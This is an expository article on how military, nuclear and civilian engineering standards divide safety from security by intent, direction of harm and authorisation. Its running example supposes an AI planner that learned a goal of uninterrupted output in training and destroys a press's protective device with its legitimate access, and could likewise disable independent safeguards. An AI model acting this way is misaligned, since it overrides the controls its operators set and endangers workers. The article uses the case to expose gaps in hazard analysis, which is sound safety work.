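# Intent as the dividing line between safety and security in engineering standards

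## What safety and security mean in engineering

Safety engineering and security engineering both try to keep technical systems from doing harm or coming to harm. Safety engineers deal mostly with breakdowns, mistakes and bad weather, and security engineers with people who want something to go wrong. Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2021) give the usual division, in which safety concerns accidental failures and security concerns malicious attacks. On this account, intent decides which discipline handles a problem. The two fields have separate methods and standards, and the division works well as long as every cause of harm is either an accident or a person with bad aims.

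### The basic vocabulary

An industrial press can be fitted with a protective device, such as a sensor that cuts the power whenever someone reaches under the ram. In this example, *harm* is the injury a worker could suffer. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, or a condition that could lead to it; here it is a moving ram with nothing to stop it. An *accident*, which US military engineers call a *mishap*, is the event in which the hazard causes harm.

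Security engineers start from an *asset*, which is anything worth protecting. A *threat* is a potential cause of damage through the compromise of an asset. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that allows a threat to cause damage, such as a factory password that nobody changed, and an *attack* is a deliberate attempt to exploit it. *Railway safety and security* (Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander, 2017) represents safety and security terms as Petri nets, diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to the next. Each set of terms forms a chain of causes, and the two chains have the same structure but different starting points. Kriaa's (2016) doctoral thesis on industrial control systems also locates the main difference in the origin of the risk, with safety analysts looking for hazards and security analysts looking for threats.

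Safety and security engineers both measure their work in terms of *risk*. The reference chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm. If the possible harms have severities s₁, s₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the risk is p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …. A press that injures someone once in 1,000 years of operation, causing 50 lost working days, carries a risk of 0.05 lost working days a year. Engineers usually work out the risk by listing hazards and estimating how likely and how severe the harm from each one is.

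*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so a safe press may still hurt somebody. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), reports nearly the same definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. *Security* is the protection of a system and its assets against deliberate or unauthorised action, though there is disagreement about whether an action must be deliberate or only unauthorised to count as a security matter.

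### What a standard is and whom it binds

A standard is a published document in which a committee of specialists sets terms, requirements and methods for a type of product or work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of them, and the US Department of Defense writes its own under the prefix MIL-STD. Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2019), a French technical reference work, explains that standards and regulations set out methods for limiting the consequences of failure because industry cannot reach zero risk. The standards most relevant to the line between safety and security are MIL-STD-882E for military systems, IEC 61508 for electronic protective systems in general, and ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles.

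ISO and IEC cannot compel anyone to follow their standards. A standard binds a company when a contract names it or a law or regulator requires it. It also has some force without either, because a court or insurer may treat it as the measure of good practice.

A company's legal duty can depend on whether a problem is classed as safety or security. Menon and Vidalis explain in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that British law requires companies to reduce safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For cyber security, operators of essential services must take measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and beyond that each organisation decides, within the law, how much risk to accept. Safety standards also prescribe integrity levels, which are grades of rigour that rise with a component's importance to safety. Menon and Vidalis find that security regulations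 seldom do. A definition in the opening pages of a standard therefore determines which causes of harm a team has to analyse and what an assessor will expect to see.

### A checksum and a forger

Accidents and attacks require different protections, as a message sent over a data cable illustrates. Suppose a controller sends a press the speed setting 407. To guard against electrical noise, it adds the digits and appends the last digit of the sum. Since 4 + 0 + 7 = 11, it sends 4071. If noise changes the 4 to a 6, the receiver computes 6 + 0 + 7 = 13 and rejects the message because the final digit is 1 instead of 3.

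Instead of a simple checksum, engineers mostly use a stronger kind called the cyclic redundancy check. It treats the message as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and appends the remainder. With a well-chosen divisor and a 32-bit remainder, it detects every burst of errors up to 32 bits long and misses only about one in four billion longer bursts.

Suppose somebody with access to the cable wants the press to run at 907. The forger adds 9 + 0 + 7 = 16, appends the last digit, 6, and sends 9076. The receiver gets the same digit, so the press speeds up. A longer checksum would not help, because the rule is public and the forger can follow it as well as the controller can. The figure of one in four billion applies only to noise, and the check fails every time against a forger who follows the rule.

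A message authentication code closes this gap. Sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender computes the appended digits from the message and the key together. Noise still almost always causes a mismatch, and a forger without the key can only guess the digits. Kriaa, drawing on work by Novak, gives this as a case where a security measure can replace a safety measure, since the code also detects accidental errors. However, someone has to keep the key secret, and the code has a tiny chance of missing a short burst of noise that the cyclic check would certainly have caught.

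The code also has a limit that extra length would not fix, because it only separates senders who have the key from those who do not, regardless of motive. The receiver will accept any setting from a technician who has the key or from a program that needs the key for its ordinary work.

### One lost device, five causes

Go back to the protective device on the press. It stops the process often, and each stop costs some production. One day the plant loses the device, in one of five ways:

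1. Random failure. A relay in the device wears out and its contacts weld together.
2. Coding error. A programmer's mistake leaves the device inactive after a restart.
3. Intruder. Someone outside the company breaks into the plant's network and disables the device.
4. Insider. A technician with legitimate access to the device misuses that access and disables it.
5. AI planner. A program schedules the plant's work and has valid access to its equipment. In training it acquired a goal, say uninterrupted output, which the device obstructs, and it destroys the device for that reason. Nobody who built or runs the planner wanted this.

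In all five cases, a worker later reaches under the ram, and the press keeps moving and crushes the worker's hand. The hazard and the harm are the same each time. An investigator who examined only the dead sensor might not be able to tell some of the cases apart.

### Three places to draw the line

The most familiar way to sort these cases is by intent. *Safety Versus Security*, a paper for the nuclear industry by Clements and StJohn-Green, defines safety as reducing the risks from hazards to an acceptable level, and security as reducing the risks from malicious action. According to the paper, safety analysis typically excludes malicious action. Under this division, the safety team handles the worn relay and the programmer's mistake, and the security team handles the intruder.

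Intent is a difficult dividing line because it comes in degrees and somebody has to infer it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a grey area in which ordinary users feed hostile inputs to an AI system out of curiosity or for amusement. It mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016, as an example of the harm that can follow. Such users mean to provoke the system, but calling them attackers seems a stretch.

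Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of harm. Clements and StJohn-Green quote a slogan from a 2013 software textbook: in safety "the system must not harm the world", and in security "the world must not harm the system". Zhao credits a similar formula to the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby and calls it useful but incomplete. This test can be applied without knowing anyone's intent. However, it classifies individual steps in a chain of events, and a single case can include both kinds. If an intruder disables the safety device on a press and the press then crushes someone's hand, the world has harmed the system first and the system has then harmed the world. Qi and colleagues, who treat direction and intent as separate dimensions, describe this same sequence of a security failure followed by a safety failure. They conclude that a system often has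 to be secure before it can be safe.

Direction also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the protective device, the planner is outside it. If the system is the whole plant, the planner is part of it, and one part of the system has destroyed another.

Security can be defined by authorisation, meaning whether the actor had permission. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the terms of both fields, defines a secure system as one that is available only for authorised actions, discloses no information without authorisation and is not altered without it. An engineer can often check permission against a written list, which is better than guessing at motives. The test also covers people who mean no harm, such as a trainee who opens a locked cabinet to see what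 is inside. Its weakness is that permission to use a tool is different from permission to do a particular thing with it, and access lists mostly record the first.

Some definitions of security don't directly use any of these distinctions. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević quote one that requires only that a system can carry out its mission despite the risks that threats pose. But "threat" must then be defined, which raises the same choices again.

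The table applies each line to the five causes, with the protective device as the system.

| Cause | Did a person intend the loss? | Where did the damage come from? | Did the actor have permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | No | Inside the device | There was no actor |
| Coding error | No | Inside the device | Yes, to write the code |
| Intruder | Yes | Outside | No |
| Insider | Yes | Outside | For access, yes; for this act, no |
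| AI planner | No | Outside | For access, yes; nobody approved this act |

The planner belongs with the relay and the coding error in the human intent column, belongs with the intruder and the insider in the direction column, and is closest to the insider in the authorisation column. Whether it counts as a safety or a security problem therefore depends on which criterion the standard's writer chose, and writers often don't state their choice.

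### The SEMA grid and the languages with one word

Engineers ran into this ambiguity well before anyone worried about AI planners. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed the existing definitions of the two words and found that they varied a good deal from one setting to another. Power engineers, for instance, have long used "security" for a grid's ability to ride out the sudden loss of a line, an event that usually involves no attacker. SEMA crosses two of the lines. One axis separates malevolent from accidental causes, and the other separates harm by the direction it travels between a system and its environment. Bouissou, Kriaa and Piètre-Cambacédès (2015), in *Dynamic graphical models for security and safety joint modeling*, a workshop talk, drew the grid with a further row for harm that one part of a system does to another. Here it is with examples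 from the press:

| Direction of harm | Accidental | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to system | Disputed: lightning burns out the device | Security: an intruder disables the device |
| System to environment | Safety: the device fails and the press injures a worker | Disputed: someone uses the press to injure a worker |
| System to system | A faulty power supply damages the device | Hostile code in one controller disables another |

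Two cells have an agreed name because classifying by intent and by direction leads to the same term. Bouissou and colleagues put question marks in the other two, where the terms differ. People who classify by intent will call the lightning strike a safety matter, while those who classify by direction will call it a security matter. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet placed definitions from power transmission, nuclear generation and telecommunications on the grid and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the three sectors.

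The grid makes such disagreements visible, as intended, but it does not cover every cause. If the system is the whole plant, the planner's act belongs in the bottom row but fits neither column well. The destruction was not accidental on the planner's part, and "malevolent" suggests an ill will that nobody in the story had. The grid also does not include authorisation.

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, so speakers need extra words to tell them apart. German has *Sicherheit* and Spanish has *seguridad*; Clements and StJohn-Green add Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Danish. They describe a briefing on nuclear security for new leaders of nuclear facilities, which translators had put into Spanish. No one noticed until the dry run that the translation had lost the distinction. They warn that a manager who hears one word for both may reject a security budget on the ground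 that *seguridad* is already funded.

Chinese engineers have the same problem with *anquan*. Zhao proposes keeping that word for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding and diplomatic protection, for security. His example is a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the hazard analysis was complete but never ask for a threat analysis. English has a separate word for each concept, but the mixed cells of the SEMA grid suggest that this helps less than one might hope.

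### Deliberate acts without malice

Avižienis and colleagues show that intent, which everything above treats as a single thing, is at least two. Their paper classifies everything that can go wrong with a computing system. A *failure* is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service, an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. They sort faults by eight criteria, each with two options, including whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether it began inside or outside the system, and whether nature or people caused it. These criteria allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the paper identifies 31 of them as likely.

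*Objective* and *intent* are separate criteria in this scheme. Faults are classified first by objective, and a fault is malicious if the people involved aimed to harm the system. Malicious faults are not classified further by intent. Nonmalicious faults are divided by whether the person acted deliberately. A nondeliberate fault is a mistake, an action the person did not mean to take or was not aware of taking. A deliberate nonmalicious fault is a bad decision, a wrong action the person took on purpose without wishing to damage anything.

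Avižienis and colleagues describe two main sources of deliberate nonmalicious faults. Developers make trade-offs, for instance to save money or keep a system fast and easy to use. Operators improvise in unforeseen situations, or knowingly break a procedure without realising what damage could follow. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has failed.

A technician who disables the press's protective device out of a grudge commits a malicious fault. The scheme can count this as an attempted intrusion even though the technician is an insider, because an intruder may be an operator or administrator who exceeds their rights. A technician who bypasses the device to meet the week's production target commits a deliberate, nonmalicious fault. Both broke a rule on purpose, and the worker's injury is the same. Sorting causes into "intended" and "unintended" leaves the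 second case unclear, because that technician intended the bypass but not the injury.

Like that technician, the AI planner acts on purpose, and the injury plays no part in its goal. But Avižienis and colleagues define "objective" in terms of the developer or the humans who interact with the system, and the planner is neither. The planner does not fit their class of intruders either. That class includes other systems, such as malicious software, but malicious software carries out its author's aims, and the planner's developers did not aim to cause the injury. Intruders also try to exceed their authority, whereas the planner used access that the plant had given it.

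The planner therefore fits most naturally under nonmalicious faults that people made during its development. The fault would be deliberate if the developers knowingly accepted a trade-off, such as granting wide access for convenience, and nondeliberate if they failed to notice what the planner had learned. This classification is workable and directs attention to the people who can prevent a repetition. However, it records the destruction of the device as the result of a design flaw, much like the coding error, and omits the distinguishing fact that the planner selected the device because the device was in its way.

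Avižienis and colleagues expected some challenges to arrive without warning as systems outgrow human understanding. They listed "emergent properties" among these, like those of HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, but their 31 classes of fault do not include one for such properties.

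## MIL-STD-882E and the US nuclear weapon safety rules

When a missile destroys its target, it kills people and wrecks equipment, but nobody in the programme that built it records a safety failure. Makers of presses or cars can treat every injury as a bad outcome, whereas weapon makers must first exclude the harm their customer wants. The US military does this with the word "unintentional".

The word "unintentional" appears in the definitions of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012). The standard covers hardware, software and infrastructure from design to disposal, so it could also apply to a press that has lost its protective device, for instance in an ammunition plant. If a contract imposes the standard without naming particular tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 bind the contractor. Section 3 contains the definitions, so their wording is part of the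 contract.

### Safety, hazard and mishap

MIL-STD-882E defines "safety" (clause 3.2.30) as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The definition mentions neither intent nor an acceptable level of risk, so every working weapon is unsafe if it is read literally. In practice, engineers aim for "system safety", a separate term for achieving acceptable risk within the limits of time, cost and military usefulness.

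Two other definitions add the restriction to unwanted harm. A "hazard" (3.2.14) is a condition that could lead to "an unplanned event or series of events" with one of those harmful results. A "mishap" (3.2.20) is an event or series of events "resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness" or damage. The definition of "mishap" also includes negative environmental impacts from planned events.

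"Unplanned" and "unintentional" mean different things. Suppose a crew test-fires a rocket motor on schedule and a fragment hits an onlooker. The crew did not intend the injury, so this is a mishap. Whether the condition behind it was a hazard depends on which event is considered, since the firing was planned but the flight of the fragment was not. If the exhaust also poisons the soil, as everyone expected, the second sentence of the mishap definition covers that damage too.

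MIL-STD-882E measures risk only for mishaps, so intent determines whether an event is included in the risk assessment. But its definitions don't specify whose intent matters.

### How the wording changed

In a conference briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Rodriguez (2012) explained some of the choices behind the definitions. The new edition had 49 definitions, up from 14 in the previous one, and the working group spent a good deal of time agreeing on them. The group added "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned. It added the sentence on planned events so that environmental specialists could use the same method of assessing risk.

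Neither reason concerns attackers. The word "typically" also suggests that the group meant "unplanned" more as a reminder than as a strict limit. The environmental sentence is better evidence of a limit, since drafters need an exception only where the general rule would exclude the case.

Three earlier editions, A (1977), C (1993) and D (2000), defined a mishap as an unplanned event, or series of events, that results in harm; by edition C the harms included damage to the environment. Edition E dropped "unplanned" and instead described the harm as "unintentional". Rodriguez gives no reason for the change. A likely reason is that the main sentence of the definition could not keep "unplanned event" once some planned events had to count as mishaps.

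The definition of a hazard changed more. In editions A and C, a hazard was a condition that could result in a mishap or was a prerequisite for one, so the restriction to unplanned events applied to hazards too. Edition D dropped the reference to mishaps and defined a hazard as any condition that can cause harm. That wording would include an unlocked door that lets in a saboteur, though this was probably unintended. In the foreword to edition D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the department committed itself to protecting people from "accidental" death and injury, and edition E has nearly the same sentence.

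### From a hazard to a code such as 1D

The standard's process has eight elements. The programme manager and the contractor document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each and list possible ways to reduce it. They then carry out the chosen measures, verify that these work, and have the proper authority accept the remaining risk. The eighth element is to keep doing this for as long as the system is in service. A shared log, the hazard tracking system, records every hazard, its risk and the decisions about it.

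To assess a risk, engineers choose one of four severity categories. A mishap is *catastrophic* if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is *critical* if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* mishaps cost someone at least one day of work, or cost $100,000 or more, and *negligible* ones fall below that. The engineers also choose a probability level from A to E. The two together give a risk assessment code, which a matrix turns into a risk level:

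| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: likely at some point | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
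| E. Improbable: so unlikely that it may never happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the press could kill a worker and this is unlikely but possible during the press's life, the code is 1D and the risk is Serious. If the worst credible result is a permanently damaged hand, the code is 2D and the risk is Medium. The risk level determines who must sign to accept the risk. In the scheme that Rodriguez shows, a programme manager can accept a Medium risk, a Serious one goes to the programme executive office, and a High one goes to the acquisition executive of the whole service or agency. A user representative must also formally agree to any Serious or High risk.

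A sixth level, F, is for hazards that engineers have removed. The Department of Defense does not allow training, warnings or protective equipment to move a hazard to this level. It prefers a design without the hazard, followed by a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe. Protective devices like the one on the press come third, warning devices fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last.

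The probability level can come from failure rates where they exist, and otherwise from the verbal descriptions in the table. A manufacturer can supply a failure rate for the press's relay, but there is no comparable record for an intruder's decision to attack.

### Grading software by its autonomy

Software causes trouble for this method even when no one is attacking. A relay wears out, and thousands of identical relays have worn out before it, but a program is usually written for one application and has no such history. The Department of Defense calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". It therefore has engineers ask how much control the software has over the hardware, and sort each function into one of five categories:

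1. *Autonomous*: the software controls hardware that matters for safety, and no one and nothing else has a planned chance to detect a problem and step in.
2. *Semi-autonomous*: the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Displays that call for an immediate response from an operator also belong here.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant*: the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Software that informs critical decisions belongs here too if it has similar backup.
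4. *Influential*: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting.
5. *No safety impact*.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only testing. A team that skips work required at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must then pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

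The AI planner's category in the running example depends on whether it has an independent safeguard. The protective device can stop the press, but the planner has valid access to the plant's equipment and can destroy the device. A safeguard that the software can remove is not independent of it, so unless there is another that is independent, the planner belongs in category 1. With a critical mishap such as a maimed hand, that gives index 1. If the device were independent, the planner would be semi-autonomous and get index 2. An engineer could determine the category from the plant's access rights, without any view on what goals the planner might develop.

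The extra work at index 1 might help less than it sounds. Reading the code could well expose a programmer's mistake like the one in the second cause, but the planner's goal came from training and is not written in any line a reviewer could read. In-depth testing would have a better chance of revealing that goal, provided the tests included situations where the device interfered with output.

### Whose intent makes harm unintentional?

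The definition of "system" (3.2.41) also bears on the five causes. A system is the organisation of hardware, software, material, facilities, personnel, data and services needed for some function. Because this includes personnel, the technician and the planner are both inside the system, so the direction of harm does not distinguish their acts from an internal breakdown.

The mishap definition uses intent, which can be read in two ways. In the first reading, harm is unintentional if the programme (the people who build, buy and run the system) did not intend it. In the second, harm is unintentional if the person or machine that caused it did not aim at it. The table applies both readings.

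| Cause | The programme's intent counts | The actor's intent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Mishap | Mishap |
| Coding error | Mishap | Mishap |
| Intruder | Mishap by the wording, though security staff would normally handle it | The loss of the device is not a mishap; the injury is, unless the intruder wanted it |
| Insider | As for the intruder | As for the intruder |
| AI planner | Mishap | The loss of the device is not a mishap; the injury is, because the planner did not aim at it |

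The crushed hand is a mishap on both readings, because edition E applies "unintentional" to the harm. The choice between them would matter more if the planner had let the press injure workers because the workers caused the stoppages. On the second reading, the risk assessment would not include that injury.

The text favours reading "unintentional" as unintended by the programme. The "planned events" in the mishap definition must be events that the programme plans, such as tests, so "unintentional" in the sentence before probably refers to the programme's intent too. The Department of Defense defines software as a combination of instructions and data, which leaves little room for it to have intentions of its own. The control categories also require the most scrutiny for software that acts without supervision, and it would make little sense to require that analysis and then exclude harm whenever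 the software had chosen it.

The department's directive on autonomous weapons supports this too. As DeLuca and Vega (2024) summarise it in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, the directive requires that commanders and operators keep their judgement over the use of force, and it calls for standards that reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so "unintended" can only mean that the people in charge did not intend the engagement.

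On this reading, the intruder's sabotage also leads to a mishap, because the programme did not intend it either. System safety engineers do not usually work that way, and the word "accidental" in the foreword supports their practice. Sections 3 and 4 mention security once, in a list of what a system specification contains. The department also states that it does not mean to make safety staff responsible for hazards that belong to other disciplines. The directive on autonomous weapons, in DeLuca and Vega's summary, lists system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity as separate items. This division of labour is the main reason the safety analysis excludes the intruder, and the definition of a mishap is only a weak one.

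No other discipline has an established responsibility for the planner. Neither the programme nor any other person intended its act, so the safety team remains responsible for it. MIL-STD-882E was probably written in 2012 without such a case in mind, but an engineer who followed it would still have to assess one.

### Change 1 and the wait for edition F

The Air Force, which maintains the standard for the whole department, issued Change 1, an amendment, on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) lists the edits in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The main addition is the term "civilian harm", which covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations. The list includes no changes to the definitions of hazard and mishap. DeLuca and Vega place the new term at clause 3.2.4, so the later clause numbers, including those of the three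 definitions above, have probably gone up by one.

The definition of civilian harm does not include the word "unintentional". The plan behind the amendment called for features such as adjustable explosive yield and the ability to abort after launch. A smaller yield protects bystanders even when the weapon hits its intended target. Teams must now identify such requirements alongside the older ones, so the standard partly accounts for harm from weapons that work as planned, although this does not make that harm a mishap with a code in the matrix.

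A full revision has been slow. US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so a working group chartered in 2021 first looked for a replacement. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found one worth evaluating, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before exposing people to it.

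DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force would prepare edition F only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, and an edition G would follow with further changes. As of late 2026, edition F has not been published. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering*, which uses the department's new name, Department of War, still names 882E and lists the working group as updating it.

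### Deliberate acts inside a safety rule

For nuclear weapons, the same department put deliberate acts into its safety rules decades ago. Its four standards date from 1960, and an earlier directive from the Department of Defense called them "Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards" and printed the words DELIBERATE and INADVERTENT in capitals. The department now calls them *surety* standards, a term that covers safety, security and control together. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, they require measures to the following effect:

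1. A weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield.
2. Deliberate arming or launch must not happen without emergency war orders or a command from competent authority.
3. Inadvertent arming or launch must not happen in any normal or credible abnormal environment.
4. Nuclear weapons must have adequate security.

The second and third standards also apply to pre-arming and to release from an aircraft. Together they cover every launch that the proper authority did not order. A crew may launch just as deliberately without valid orders as with them, so authorisation, not intent, separates the two cases. The manual lists MIL-STD-882E among its references, but MIL-STD-882E has no comparable test in its mandatory sections.

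The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the current policy instruction, repeats the first three standards and rewrites the fourth. The new fourth standard requires measures against unauthorised access and actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorised arming or launch. In the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The release gives digital threats as the reason for the update.

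The new wording does not take effect until the department publishes the rules that implement it. The Department of Defense's index of manuals, *DoD Issuances*, still lists the 2014 manual. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (January 2026) cites both the new instruction and the old manual. For now, the older fourth standard appears to remain in force.

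Engineers meet the second and third standards by different means. For malfunctions, the Department of Defense sets numerical limits. Before launch, the chance that faulty components set off a warhead must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions. There is no such limit for deliberate acts. The main protection against those is *use control*, which includes locks that require a code to arm a weapon and the separate storage of critical parts. Under a Department of Defense (1996) manual, the department already relied on use control for the second standard. It used probabilistic risk assessment for the first and third standards and analysed unauthorised launches separately.

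Some measures protect against both mistakes and sabotage. At least two authorised people must be present for almost any operation on a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an "incorrect or unauthorized" procedure, so the second person can catch either. Under the Department of Defense instruction, people with access to secret information on how to bypass a weapon's protections may not serve on a two-person team if doing so could give them access to a weapon. The rule separates knowledge from opportunity, whereas the plant in the running example gave its planner both.

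Suppose the lost device is a lock on a weapon's arming circuit and the weapon arms as a result. The worn relay and the coding error fall under the third standard. The intruder and the insider fall under the second, and the intruder also falls under the fourth, as a failure of security. The planner falls under the second standard if a program can act deliberately and under the third if it cannot. The rules forbid the outcome either way, whereas under MIL-STD-882E the answer to a similar question can determine whether anyone assesses the risk.

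Intent still matters for the choice of protection. The manual describes the coded locks as a delay to "deliberate unauthorized human acts", but they can't stop a program that holds the code. The numerical limits cover component failures, and the planner is not a failing component. The software rules come closer to covering it. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes an Air Force certification meant to ensure that equipment neither sends a weapon unintended signals nor helps anyone send unauthorised ones. An arming signal from the planner would be unauthorised whatever its motive, though the phrase "aid in providing" suggests that the drafters had a human sender in mind.

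The Department of Energy, which designs and maintains the warheads, draws the line differently. Its order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026) requires two independent measures against every credible path to an unintended detonation, and separate measures against "malevolent acts". An unauthorised act without malevolence counts as a possible start of an accident, so it belongs to the safety analysis. That analysis therefore covers a technician who skips a step to save time, while security and use control cover one who means harm. A companion order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), covers protection against deliberate unauthorised acts.

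This arrangement covers the planner, whose act was unauthorised but not malevolent. If a program's behaviour does not count as an "act", it can count as an equipment malfunction, which the analysis also covers. Either way, the safety analysts would have to show that two measures each interrupt the path to detonation, and that the second still works after the first has failed. If the planner had valid access to both measures, they would no longer be independent, because it could disable both for a single reason.

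## IEC 61508: malevolent action in the hazard analysis

MIL-STD-882E limits its risk assessment to harm that is "unintentional". IEC 61508, the general civilian standard for electronic protective systems, has no such word in its definitions of harm, hazard and safety. These definitions cover a crushed hand whether the cause was sabotage or a worn-out relay. The standard treats attacks and accidents differently later, in the clauses on what a team must analyse and what it must then do.

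The first edition dates from the late 1990s and the second, still in force, from 2010. The standard has some legal weight in Britain. Ladkin's *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (2019) reports that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, has long used it as a guide when deciding whether to act against a company whose electronic system has harmed someone.

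### Safety functions and ISO/IEC Guide 51

IEC 61508 concerns *equipment under control*, such as the press, and the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from it. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software, and four more parts contain definitions and guidance. Committees have adapted the standard for process plants, railways and road vehicles.

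ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in protective systems, reproduces the main definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards published it as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A *safety function* is one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. On the press, the safety function is to cut the power when someone reaches under the ram, and the sensor, relay and program that do this form a *safety-related system*. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly.

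The method comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes how engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each one, compare it with the risk they can accept, and reduce it if it is too high. The likelihood of each size of loss is often hard to work out, so they assume the worst case instead of calculating the expected loss. Ladkin gives the British figure for acceptable risk as an added chance of death of one in a million per year.

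Much as in MIL-STD-882E, engineers prefer a safer design to a protective device, and a protective device to information for users. Functional safety falls under protective devices. In a plant that relies on it, the machine is still dangerous and people depend on a device to protect them, so losing that device is serious.

### The four safety integrity levels

The amount of risk that a safety function has to remove determines its *safety integrity level*, or SIL. There are four levels, each with a numerical target. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the target is a probability of dangerous failure each time it has to act. If it has to act more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

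| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use) | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
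| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The last column converts the hourly rates into years of non-stop operation.

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years, and its owners can tolerate an explosion from overheating once in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off can then fail at most once in every 500 overheatings, which puts it in SIL 2. The device on the press stops the process often, so its target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 2 allows at most about one such failure in 110 years of continuous running.

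No one may claim a figure below the bottom of the SIL 4 range for a single system. According to the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), these limits represent what is achievable at present for relatively complex systems.

### Random and systematic failures

A *random hardware failure* happens at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded. The welded relay on the press is an example. An engineer can check the relay's known failure rate against the target.

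A *systematic failure* has a deterministic link to some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. The programmer's mistake causes a systematic failure because every device with the same program, including a new one of the same model, will stay inactive after a restart. When protective systems consisted only of hardware, engineers worried mainly about random failures. Systematic failures became the larger concern as software took over safety functions.

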